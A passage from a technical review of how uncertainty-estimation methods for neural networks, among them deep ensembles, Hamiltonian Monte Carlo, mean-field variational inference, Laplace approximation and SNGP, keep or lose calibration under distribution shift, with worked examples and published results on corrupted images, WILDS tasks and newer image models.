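of the images. For two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes, that is 18.9%. In their experiments even independently trained networks disagreed less than the formula predicts.

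One reason deep ensembles can fail is that their members share training data. Random initialization only varies the predictions that the data don't determine. Suppose most carcinoma slides in the training data came from a scanner that gives images a bluish tint. Every network can then lower its training loss by using the tint, whatever its starting weights. If another hospital uses that scanner for benign slides, all the members are likely to predict carcinoma, and their agreement makes the ensemble confident. Adding members doesn't help, because it only brings the ensemble closer to the average over all possible training runs, which contains the same error.

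A shared architecture also causes errors, because members built the same way extrapolate the same way. Far from the data, each ReLU network assigns almost all its probability to one class, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that choose the most popular class. With five members and two classes, that limit can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If the members choose different classes, the ensemble's confidence is appropriately low. But in the example with nucleus diameters, every member would learn from the same slides that larger nuclei mean carcinoma. If a scanner doubled all the readings, the members would make the same mistake with the same confidence.

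Abe and colleagues found that mixing architectures in an ensemble brought no extra robustness. They built ensembles from randomly chosen networks of similar accuracy but different designs, and these ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. The members still shared their training data. Members that also start from the same pretrained weights share even more, which is a problem for ensembles of fine-tuned language models.

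### Whether cheaper ensembles keep the benefit

BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member $i$ two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's own weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top}) ,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In effect, each member rescales the rows and columns of the same matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, and BatchEnsemble needs 1.008 million.

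In Zamyatin and colleagues' test, BatchEnsemble was hardly better calibrated than a single network, and its members barely disagreed. On a smaller network for handwritten digits, the members' weights and answers were nearly identical. Because every member had to be trained on all the data, BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network. The method's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, but Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that gain came from the larger networks.

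Blørstad and colleagues found the opposite on tabular and time series data, where BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on most measures, with and without shift. They suggest that weight sharing within image networks makes it hard for the members to differ, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the failure on digits, where the network did not share weights in this way.

The size of the networks may explain both results, though neither study tested this. In Blørstad and colleagues' house-price model, BatchEnsemble had 3,704 parameters and a single network had 1,410, so the members' own parameters outnumbered the shared ones. The members' own parameters added less than 1% to the 18-layer image network and roughly 8% to the digit network. Members with so few parameters of their own have little room to differ.

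Gillis and Trappenberg see limited diversity as the recurring problem with methods that share parameters. Snapshot ensembles, which save several networks during one training run, usually stay near one solution, which is consistent with Fort and colleagues' results. Gillis and Trappenberg are more positive about SNGP, a single network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. SNGP addresses the main weakness of last-layer methods by constraining the earlier layers so that inputs far from the training data still produce unfamiliar features. They report that it matches deep ensembles in calibration while using close to the compute of one network.

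Engineers can also build an ensemble from the networks they train for cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts and train five networks, each without one of the parts, mainly to estimate accuracy. Averaging the networks' predictions gives an ensemble with no extra training. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in medical scans, does this by default. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of uncertainty in such outlines and found that seven had called a cross-validation ensemble a deep ensemble.

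The difference matters because each cross-validation network is trained on only 80% of the data, so the networks may disagree just because one of them had no examples of a rare condition. Kirscher and colleagues trained both kinds of ensemble on MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina. The outlines were about equally accurate, but on familiar data the deep ensembles were better calibrated, with average calibration errors of 0.167, 0.183 and 0.179, compared with 0.193, 0.196 and 0.199 for the cross-validation ensembles.

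For the shifted tests, the researchers held out MRI patients from another site, CT scans with cysts that distort an organ's outline, and retinal photographs from another eye centre. The deep ensembles' calibration error was lower by 0.025, 0.015 and 0.008 respectively, but only the CT difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, and the MRI test had just four patients. A measure focused on organ edges also favoured deep ensembles on all three tests, by 0.004 to 0.016. If a hospital already has five cross-validation networks, training five more on the full data could therefore be expected to improve calibration at a new site only modestly.

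## Does more exact Bayesian inference fix the problem?

Deep ensembles aren't designed to approximate the posterior, and Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference approximate it only roughly. These methods may lose calibration under shift because their approximations are poor, in which case a better one should restore it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that comes close to exact Bayesian inference but needs an enormous amount of compute. HMC beat every less compute-intensive method on ordinary images, but on corrupted images it was about as accurate as a single ordinary network.

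### Near-exact inference on corrupted images

HMC treats a network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape, where lower ground means higher posterior probability. It repeats four steps:

1. Push the particle in a random direction.
2. Simulate its path in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient over the whole training set.
3. Accept or reject the weights where it stops, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation.
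4. Save the current weights as one sample.

With enough samples, the saved weights follow the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran three independent chains of samples for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and kept 240 samples from each. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. In total, the run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 passes for an ordinary network.

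| Method | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 18.7 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 11.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 11.1 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 78.8 | 10.5 |

(None of these networks used data augmentation, which doesn't fit easily into the Bayesian formula, so the accuracies are lower than usual.)

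The corrupted column averages over all types and severities of corruption. At high severities, the single network outperformed HMC. The most robust method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is a biased sampler that needs little compute and works by adding random noise to ordinary training steps. Two refined versions of it agreed with HMC more often on corrupted images but were less accurate on them (76.4% and 73.4%). Izmailov's group suggest that good performance on corrupted data may even be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

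HMC's log-likelihood on corrupted images was poor, but its calibration was mixed, with a better ECE than other methods on some corruptions and a worse one on others. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with a smaller network, found that HMC had a better ECE than a single network on average, but a much worse one than a deep ensemble under strong corruption. Deep ensembles also take far less compute than HMC.

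HMC did better on inputs from unknown classes. The first study measured how often an unknown image received lower confidence than a familiar one. For images of house numbers, HMC scored 88.1%, the deep ensemble 85.3%, and a specialized detector 99.1%. For CIFAR-100 images, HMC and the deep ensemble were almost equal, at 85.7% and 85.3%.

### Had the sampler converged?

HMC samples the exact posterior only if it runs long enough, and nobody can prove that a particular run did. A standard check compares the variation within each chain to the variation when all chains are pooled. A ratio near 1 means the chains are hard to tell apart. On clean CIFAR-10 images, 91% of the predicted probabilities had a ratio below 1.1, although some individual weights had very high ratios. Izmailov and colleagues found no evidence of a problem in the predictions.

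In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) repeated the check on corrupted images, using the same saved samples. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of the clean test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. The small number of samples per chain can't explain this, because artificial chains built by resampling the first one agreed on more than 94% of images. Each real chain therefore seems to have explored only part of the posterior, and another chain would probably reach regions that the first three missed. Averaging over those regions might have made the predictions more robust, so 70.9% may understate what exact inference could achieve.

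Others view disagreement between chains more favourably. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found large differences between the chains of a well-calibrated model, and argues that a convergence check shouldn't penalize them because sampling works by visiting different solutions. This is a good reason to pool several chains, but it doesn't show that three are enough. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that on a regression benchmark, longer runs improved the checks on the weights but hardly changed the predictions. However, a chain can run for longer and still never reach some regions.

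Convergence turns out to matter less than it might, because there is an argument that even a perfect sampler would be fragile under shift.

### A feature that is always zero

Suppose a model estimates tumour diameter from several measurements of a slide, one of which is the amount of marking ink on the glass. At the first hospital nobody marks slides, so this measurement is zero throughout training. Call its weight $w_k$ and all the other weights $w_{-k}$. The model multiplies $w_k$ by zero on every training slide, so the training data are equally probable whatever $w_k$ is. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights, as the usual normal priors do, the posterior splits into two factors:

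$$p(w \mid D) = \underbrace{\frac{p(D \mid w_{-k})\, p(w_{-k})}{Z}}_{\text{posterior of the other weights}} \times \underbrace{p(w_k)}_{\text{prior}} ,$$

where $Z$ is a normalizing constant. The ink weight keeps its prior, say a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary training with regularization penalizes large weights, so it sets $w_k$ to zero. (Without regularization the weight would stay at its starting value, which is usually small as well.)

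The second hospital does mark its slides, and one has an ink level of 3. In a linear model, the ink adds a term $3w_k$ to the estimate, and this term has mean 0 and variance $3^2 \times 1 = 9$. If the other measurements give 16 millimetres with a variance of 1, the total variance is 10. The 90% interval widens from about 14.4–17.6 to 10.8–21.2 millimetres. The estimate stays at 16, which the regularized model also predicts, so the Bayesian model has lost no accuracy. Its wider interval is reasonable, since the training data contain no information about whether ink matters.

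In a deep network, the ink feeds into many hidden units, each with its own random weight $w$, and the ReLU function then sets negative values to 0. For example, a unit might compute $\max(0, z + 3w)$, where $z$ comes from the familiar measurements. If $z = 0$, the unit should output 0, but its average output over the prior is about 1.2 because ReLU removes only the negative errors. If $z = 1$ and the sampled weight is −1, the unit outputs 0 and the information in $z$ is lost. Later layers then receive features unlike any in training.

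Averaging over samples can't undo this damage. Izmailov and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that when the unfamiliar feature is large enough, the class each sampled network picks depends only on its weights, not on the rest of the input. If the sampled networks pick different classes, their average has low confidence, so calibration can stay good even when accuracy drops sharply. That would fit the mixed ECE results above. The follow-up study objects that a model shouldn't be so uncertain about an image that is still clearly recognizable, even if its low confidence could be defended as honest.

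The argument also applies to any combination of features that is constant in training, not only to features that are always zero. If two measurements are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the distribution over the difference stays at its prior. If a shift makes the measurements differ, that difference in weights affects the predictions. The same applies to small image patches in a convolutional network.

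The follow-up study has good evidence for this account. The corner pixels of handwritten digits in MNIST are always black, and some other combinations of pixels hardly vary. Along these directions, the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly, while ordinary training had set the weights near zero. Noise added along the 50 least variable directions badly hurt the Bayesian average but not the ordinary network. Along the 50 most variable directions, the two were about equally robust. The account also explains why moving the digit sideways does less harm than noise, since most small patches still look like patches from the training set.

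Cheaper methods partly escape the problem because they are less faithful to the posterior. Every member of a deep ensemble sets its unused weights near zero, and so does a network trained with dropout. Mean-field variational inference can copy the prior for a single unused weight, but not for most combinations of weights, because it treats all weights as independent. On digits, its accuracy under heavy noise fell between the other two:

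| Method | Clean digits (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Brightness (%) | Stripes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regularized network | 98.5 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9 | 62.5 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

### Changing the prior

Since the unused weights keep their prior, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps them small. For the first layer they use

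$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I) ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior variance is then large along directions in which the inputs vary and only $\epsilon$ along directions in which they don't. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an ink level of 3 adds a variance of 0.09 to the linear model's estimate instead of 9.

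For a small convolutional network on digits, the new prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC with this prior was the only version of HMC that consistently matched deep ensembles in ECE and log-likelihood. The prior did not help the digit network much with fog or changes in brightness, which raise all the pixel values together. A second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights small, greatly improved results in those two cases.

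Neither prior works in every case. The Bayesian average still did worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The covariance prior also failed on digits where ten marked pixels revealed the class in the training data but not in the test data. A convolutional network using it scored 64.4%, compared with 64.3% under the standard prior, 73.0% for a deep ensemble and 48.6% for a single network. The marked pixels vary a lot in the training data, so this prior allows large weights on them.

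The covariance prior also has a drawback that accuracy on corrupted images does not reveal. It in effect assumes that whatever never varied in training does not matter. This is right for noise in the corner of a picture, but if the second hospital inks only its largest tumours, it is wrong, and the added variance of 0.09 would be far too small. The training data fit both cases equally well, so which one the model assumes depends on the prior.

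Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, change the prior in the opposite direction, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. Their prior depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs. To fit the method without data from a real shift, they draw small random samples from the training set and treat the differences between them as simulated shifts. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. However, the samples contain only training inputs, so they can't simulate a shift in which a feature that was zero in every training example becomes nonzero.

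### Overconfidence between clusters of data

Mean-field variational inference withstands noise better than HMC, but its independence assumption causes a different problem. When training data form two clusters, a method should be confident in each cluster and uncertain in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that mean-field methods fail to represent this "in-between" uncertainty.

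A model with two weights shows how it happens. Let

$$f(x) = a \max(0, x) + b \max(0, x - 1) ,$$

and give $a$ and $b$ independent normal priors with variance 1. The training data are some points at or below $x = 0$, where the output is always zero, and one measurement at $x = 2$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. At $x = 2$ the output is $2a + b$, so the data determine that sum but not $a$ itself. At $x = 1$, in the gap, the output is $a$.

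| Standard deviation of the output | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| At the measured point ($x = 2$) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| In the gap ($x = 1$) | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Under the exact posterior, $a$ can be high as long as $b$ is low. The mean-field approximation treats the two weights as independent, so if both varied widely, most samples would not fit the measurement. The approximation therefore gives both weights a narrow range, which makes its predictions most confident where there is no data.

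Sharma and colleagues saw the effect in a small network trained on about 1,000 points. When every weight was random, the mean-field network showed too little uncertainty in the gap between training points. Making only the output layer random produced far more uncertainty there, with 200 times fewer random weights. Both versions assumed independent weights, so that assumption can't fully explain the low uncertainty. Blundell and colleagues' intervals did widen in gaps, which also suggests that the failure depends on the set-up.

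HMC, which can capture dependencies between weights, represented in-between uncertainty well in a similar test with about 50 points. But Sharma and colleagues also tried it on real regression datasets, sorting the cases by one feature and holding out the middle 10% as the test set. As they sampled more of the weights, the predictions improved at first and then got worse. Accounting for all the possible functions in a gap therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions there.

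### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation adds uncertainty to a trained network. It fits a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, which is wider in directions where changing the weights worsens the fit less. Computing this for millions of weights is impractical, so engineers usually apply it only to the last layer. Kristiadi and colleagues proposed this version in 2020 to correct the extreme confidence of ReLU networks far from their training data, and Daxberger and colleagues released general software for it in 2021.

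If $h$ is the list of features entering the last layer and $\Sigma_j$ the covariance of the weights for class $j$, the variance of that class's score is

$$\text{Var}(z_j) = h^{\top} \Sigma_j\, h .$$

Doubling every feature doubles the score and also doubles its standard deviation, so the score can no longer outgrow its own uncertainty.

In the earlier example with nucleus diameters, carcinoma's lead over benign growth was $x - 10$. Suppose the Laplace approximation makes the lead $s(x - 10)$, where the slope $s$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. For the benign slide that a faulty scanner measures as 18 micrometres, the confidence in carcinoma then falls only from 0.9997 to about 0.97. Far from the data, as with an ensemble of ReLU networks, the average confidence approaches the share of samples that favour the more popular class, here 97.7%. This limit may be high, and if more training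 data halve the standard deviation to 0.25, it rises to 99.997%.

The evidence under shift is mixed. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares methods for fine-tuning a language model on school science questions. A post-hoc method labelled LA, apparently the Laplace approximation, had the lowest ECE on familiar questions and on two similar question sets. On larger shifts, the paper's own method, which learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning, did better in computing, law and health, though its ECE there was still 0.11 to 0.17. It did not do better in engineering.

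Applying the approximation to more of the network doesn't seem to help. When Sharma and colleagues applied it to only the first and last layers, they used 900 times fewer random weights than when they applied it to every layer, and got a slightly better NLL on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, comparing nine methods in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained two kinds of network to recognize sleep stages from recordings of ordinary mice, then tested them on narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories and rats. Six of the methods, including last-layer Laplace, mean-field variational inference and Langevin dynamics, stay around a single trained solution. The other three, including deep ensembles, combine several independent solutions, and did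 best. Averaging over weights generally improved accuracy and calibration under shift, with only modest gains on mice like those used in training. It did not help identify recordings on which human scorers disagreed, as expected if averaging mainly captures epistemic uncertainty. The shifts were natural, but four of the five shifted groups had only four to eight recordings each.

This agrees with Fort and colleagues' finding that independent training runs differ in ways that samples around one solution do not. Covering more solutions seems to matter more than describing the area around one solution accurately.

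### Networks that preserve distance

The main weakness of last-layer methods is feature collapse. If two inputs have nearly the same features, the formula for $\text{Var}(z_j)$ gives them nearly the same variance. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) counters this by limiting how much each layer can distort distances.

Many image networks consist of blocks that add a correction to their input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose training keeps $g$ from stretching any distance by more than a factor $c$, with $c < 1$. Then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

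$$(1 - c)\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1 + c)\,\|x - x'\| .$$

The left side rules out complete collapse, since two different inputs can't have identical features. The variance of the last layer's Gaussian process is low near the features of the training data and rises with distance, which brings the class probabilities closer together. Far from the training data, the prediction can return to equal probabilities, whereas last-layer Laplace only lowers the limit on confidence.

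The guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, distances may shrink to $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth, of their original size. The guarantee doesn't cover layers that reduce an image's resolution, which discard information. Distance between images is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Slightly brightening a slide changes every pixel without affecting the diagnosis, which can depend on a few abnormal cells that take up hardly any pixels.

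A newer test gives some indirect support to Gillis and Trappenberg's favourable summary of SNGP. Lehmann and colleagues attached a Gaussian process to the features of pretrained networks for satellite images. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, it roughly halved overconfidence, measured by signed ECE, at similar accuracy. An ensemble of output layers helped only partly. SNGP's distance-preserving constraint has to apply while the earlier layers are learning, but these networks were already trained, so the improvement supports the Gaussian process more than the constraint.

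## Do the findings hold for real-world shifts and newer pretrained models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from artificially damaged images and from networks trained only on data for one task. Later studies tested natural shifts, such as photographs from new cameras, and networks pretrained on large general collections. Deep ensembles still improve calibration on shifted images, but they gave almost no improvement for fine-tuned language models. Some newer image models have a lower ECE on corrupted images than on clean ones, mainly because they are already underconfident on clean images. Temperature scaling still fails under strong shift, and it can make calibration worse in these newer models.

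### Ensembles on natural shifts

Seligmann and colleagues compared more than a dozen methods on six of the ten WILDS datasets. They left Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset, out of the main comparison. Much of the performance drop on Camelyon17 came from batch normalization, a layer that rescales features using statistics from training, rather than from the new hospital's images themselves.

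For five of the six tasks, they fine-tuned a pretrained network, meaning they continued its training on data for the new task. The table compares a single network with a deep ensemble on the shifted test data for those five tasks.

| Task | Shift | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs (iWildCam) | New camera locations | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.140 | 0.019 |
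| Land use in satellite images (FMoW) | Different years | 0.518 | 0.569 | 0.353 | 0.128 |
| Genetic treatments of cells (RxRx1) | New experimental batches | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.262 | 0.071 |
| Star ratings of reviews (Amazon) | New reviewers | 0.655 | 0.659 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Group with the lowest accuracy | 0.420 | 0.419 | 0.353 | 0.349 |

(RxRx1 has 1,139 classes, so an accuracy of 0.083 is far better than guessing.)

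On the three image tasks, the ensemble cut the ECE by 64 to 86%, partly by raising accuracy and partly by lowering confidence. On the camera-trap photographs, accuracy rose by about 4 points while average confidence fell by about 8, from 0.85 to 0.77. Rahaman and Thiery described this lowering of confidence, which improved calibration here because the single networks were heavily overconfident.

Ensembles can still have large calibration errors in parts of the data. In the region of the world where the satellite model was least accurate, the ensemble's ECE was 0.271, about half the single network's 0.526.

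Averaging can also turn overconfidence into underconfidence on natural shifts. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, a single camera-trap network was overconfident by 0.052, while an ensemble of such networks was underconfident by 0.046. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles are reliably less confident than single networks but not necessarily better calibrated.

Methods that use only one network were less consistent. Last-layer Laplace had the lowest ECE among them on the camera-trap photographs (0.053), but on the satellite images its ECE of 0.449 was worse than the plain network's, and its accuracy fell to 0.371. SNGP, which is designed to preserve distances, had an ECE of 0.160 on the camera-trap photographs and 0.273 on the cells, slightly worse than a plain network on both. These results do not fit Gillis and Trappenberg's summary that SNGP matches deep ensembles. The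 set-up may partly explain the mismatch. The image networks were already pretrained, and the usual settings allow a layer to stretch distances by up to a factor of 6, but SNGP is only guaranteed to preserve distances when that factor is below 1.

### Language models that start from one checkpoint

The two text tasks are the clearest exception to the ensemble's success. For both, the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, several times and averaged the predictions, which hardly changed accuracy or calibration.

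Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights and converged to the same solution. Short training was probably not the cause, since the toxic-comment models trained for 84,000 steps, compared with 97,000 for the camera-trap models. A shared starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also started from one pretrained checkpoint, with only their last layers initialized differently, and they improved a great deal. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the text ensembles' failure may be specific to that model.

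The toxic-comment task also shows how a good overall figure can hide a bad one. Over all the comments, the single network was 91.6% accurate with an ECE of 0.012. In the group with the lowest accuracy, it was right only 42% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.77. The groups depend on which demographic groups a comment mentions. (Choosing the group with the lowest accuracy makes overconfidence more likely to appear there, but a gap of 35 points is too large to dismiss.)

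SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to weights saved late in training, lowered the ECE in the worst group from 0.353 to 0.197. It also raised the ECE over all comments from 0.012 to 0.152, because it made the model less confident in all its predictions, including the correct ones. Last-layer variational inference raised accuracy in the worst group from 0.420 to 0.537 but left the ECE about the same, at 0.362. Monte Carlo dropout improved calibration on the reviews and worsened it on the worst group of comments. None of these methods helps fine-tuned language models as dependably as ensembles help image models.

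### Intervals that miss the true value

The sixth task is a regression problem, estimating an index of household wealth in Africa from satellite images. Seligmann and colleagues found that on the shifted images, the coverage of the single network's intervals was on average 38 percentage points too low. An ensemble reduced the gap to 28 points, and the best method, a form of variational inference with several components, reduced it to 21, so even its intervals were much too narrow.

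Shift accounted for only part of the single network's gap, which was already 35 points on in-distribution images. The researchers had fixed the noise at a standard deviation of 0.1, the value the plain network reached when the noise was learned during training. The network's typical error on new images was much larger, at 0.42 on in-distribution images and 0.52 on shifted ones. If those errors follow a normal distribution, an interval meant to have 90% coverage contains the true value about 30% of the time on the first set and 25% on the second. The network had presumably fitted its training images so closely that the leftover error on them was a poor guide to its error on new ones.

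An ensemble widens these intervals by adding the members' disagreement to the variance. This helps, but the disagreement is not nearly large enough to make up for a noise estimate that is too small by a factor of four or five.

### Pretraining, ensembling and their price

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of images in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and chest X-rays from a different patient population. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data.

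Starting from a foundation model improved calibration under shift no matter which recalibration method the researchers used afterwards. After comparing models of different sizes, they attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than to the foundation models' larger size. Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated than single models, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

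This last finding may differ from the failure of ensembles on text because the ensembles were built differently. Roschewitz and colleagues drew the members at random from a pool of models, so an ensemble could combine networks with different designs and pretraining. Its members could therefore differ more from one another than several copies of DistilBERT could. The data also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

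Many of the gains under shift come with somewhat worse calibration on in-distribution data. The tissue network from earlier had a signed ECE of −0.05 at the first hospital and −0.25 at the second. If a method lowered the network's confidence by 15 points everywhere without changing its accuracy, the signed ECE would become +0.10 at the first hospital and −0.10 at the second. The ECE would double on the familiar data while falling by more than half on the shifted data. To avoid this trade-off, a method must lower confidence more on shifted images than on familiar ones.

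Label smoothing and entropy regularization, two training techniques that discourage high confidence, illustrate the trade-off. Label smoothing replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones. With four classes and a smoothing of 0.05, the target is 0.9625 for the right class and 0.0125 for each of the others. Entropy regularization rewards the model for spreading probability over the classes. Among models trained from scratch and not recalibrated, those trained with both techniques had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, their ECE was half that of models trained with the ordinary loss. On familiar images, however, their ECE was often higher than that of models trained with the ordinary loss. After recalibration, no training technique was consistently better than the ordinary loss.

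They also added photographs of textures to the held-out images used for recalibration, about one for every ten ordinary images. No label is correct for these photographs, so including them presumably raises the fitted temperature. For single models, adding them improved calibration under shift with every recalibration method, even on medical images that look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with the added photographs did at least as well as a newer method designed for shift. Because that method normally uses unrelated images too, the comparison suggests that its advantage came from them.

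For ensembles, the extra pictures often made calibration worse on both shifted and familiar data. Averaging already lowers an ensemble's confidence, so lowering it again can easily make the ensemble underconfident.

The best way to recalibrate an ensemble depends on whether it will face shifted data. Rahaman and Thiery had recommended averaging the members' predictions first and then fitting a temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this order gave lower ECE on familiar images for most tasks, but that fitting a temperature to each member before averaging worked better under shift. When each member is calibrated, their average is somewhat underconfident, which is a calibration error on familiar data but offsets some of the overconfidence caused by shift.

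### Newer architectures

Calibration under shift also varies between model families, even without recalibration or ensembling. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families, on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it. As corruption became more severe, ECE rose more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. Neither of these two families uses convolutions, and Vision Transformers treat patches of an image like the words of a sentence.

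Model size also affected calibration. After temperature scaling, larger models in a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. The result on corrupted images runs counter to the worry, which goes back to Guo and colleagues, that bigger networks would keep getting less trustworthy.

Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major influence on calibration, and did not think pretraining explained the differences between models. They compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the expected calibration error on clean images was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively.

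Roschewitz and colleagues did find a benefit from pretraining four years later, but they tested something different. The 2021 study varied the amount of pretraining for networks that were all then trained on ImageNet's million images, and it measured calibration on clean images. The 2025 study compared pretrained models with models that had no pretraining, on other tasks and on shifted data. More pretraining may add little when the task already supplies a million examples from the same source.

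The 2021 study also gives a reason not to accept a large loss of accuracy for a small improvement in ECE. It compared two models, the first with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the second with an ECE 0.009 lower. If a user can pass low-confidence images to a person at a fixed cost, the first model costs less to use at any referral rate up to 70%.

### Two errors that cancel

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer). On clean ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. The newer models were also underconfident, which is unusual.

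As image corruption became more severe, the older models' ECE rose, as in every earlier study, while the newer models' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the newer models' ECE was also 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original images, while the older models' was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

ECE can fall under shift even when a network's confidence drops less than its accuracy. Suppose, hypothetically, that a shift lowers the accuracy of two networks by 25 points and their confidence by only 17, and that each network's errors are either all overconfident or all underconfident, both before and after the shift. Confidence then rises by 8 points relative to accuracy in both networks. This lowers ECE for a network that was more than 4 points underconfident before the shift, and raises it for one that was already overconfident.

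| | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, shifted | Confidence, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Newer network | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Newer network, temperature-scaled | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

Under the shift, both networks' confidence falls 8 points less than their accuracy. This adds to the older network's slight initial overconfidence but nearly cancels the newer network's initial underconfidence of 9 points. The newer network's low ECE is therefore a coincidence of the shift's severity, since a milder shift would leave it underconfident and a stronger one would make it overconfident.

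The last row shows the effect of temperature scaling. Because the newer network is underconfident on clean images, the best temperature is below 1, which raises its confidence. A 9-point rise on both clean and shifted images would remove the calibration error on clean images, along with the underconfidence that had offset the effect of the shift.

Hekler and colleagues measured this harm. On EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no recalibration. Three methods more flexible than temperature scaling also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. For ConvNeXt, recalibration helped on ImageNet-V2 but worsened calibration on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. This is probably also why temperature scaling harmed Ovadia and colleagues' advertising network.

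Cancellation also occurs in older architectures, such as the 20-layer network that Seligmann and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. It appears in their results when the signed ECE is tracked from clean images to the most severe corruption. HMC here refers to the samples Izmailov and colleagues published.

| Method | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
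| Single network | −0.045 | −0.080 | −0.128 | −0.217 | −0.172 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.003 | −0.003 | −0.027 | −0.075 | −0.078 |
| SWAG | +0.042 | +0.047 | +0.031 | −0.012 | −0.054 |
| HMC | +0.068 | +0.064 | +0.017 | −0.054 | −0.122 |

At severity 5, HMC had a smaller calibration error than the ensemble, but only because it had started out underconfident. Its calibration had moved further, by 0.122 compared with 0.078. SWAG also started underconfident, but its calibration moved less than the ensemble's, so its starting point only partly explains its good result at severity 5. Comparing methods under shift therefore requires looking at the change in signed ECE as well as the final ECE.

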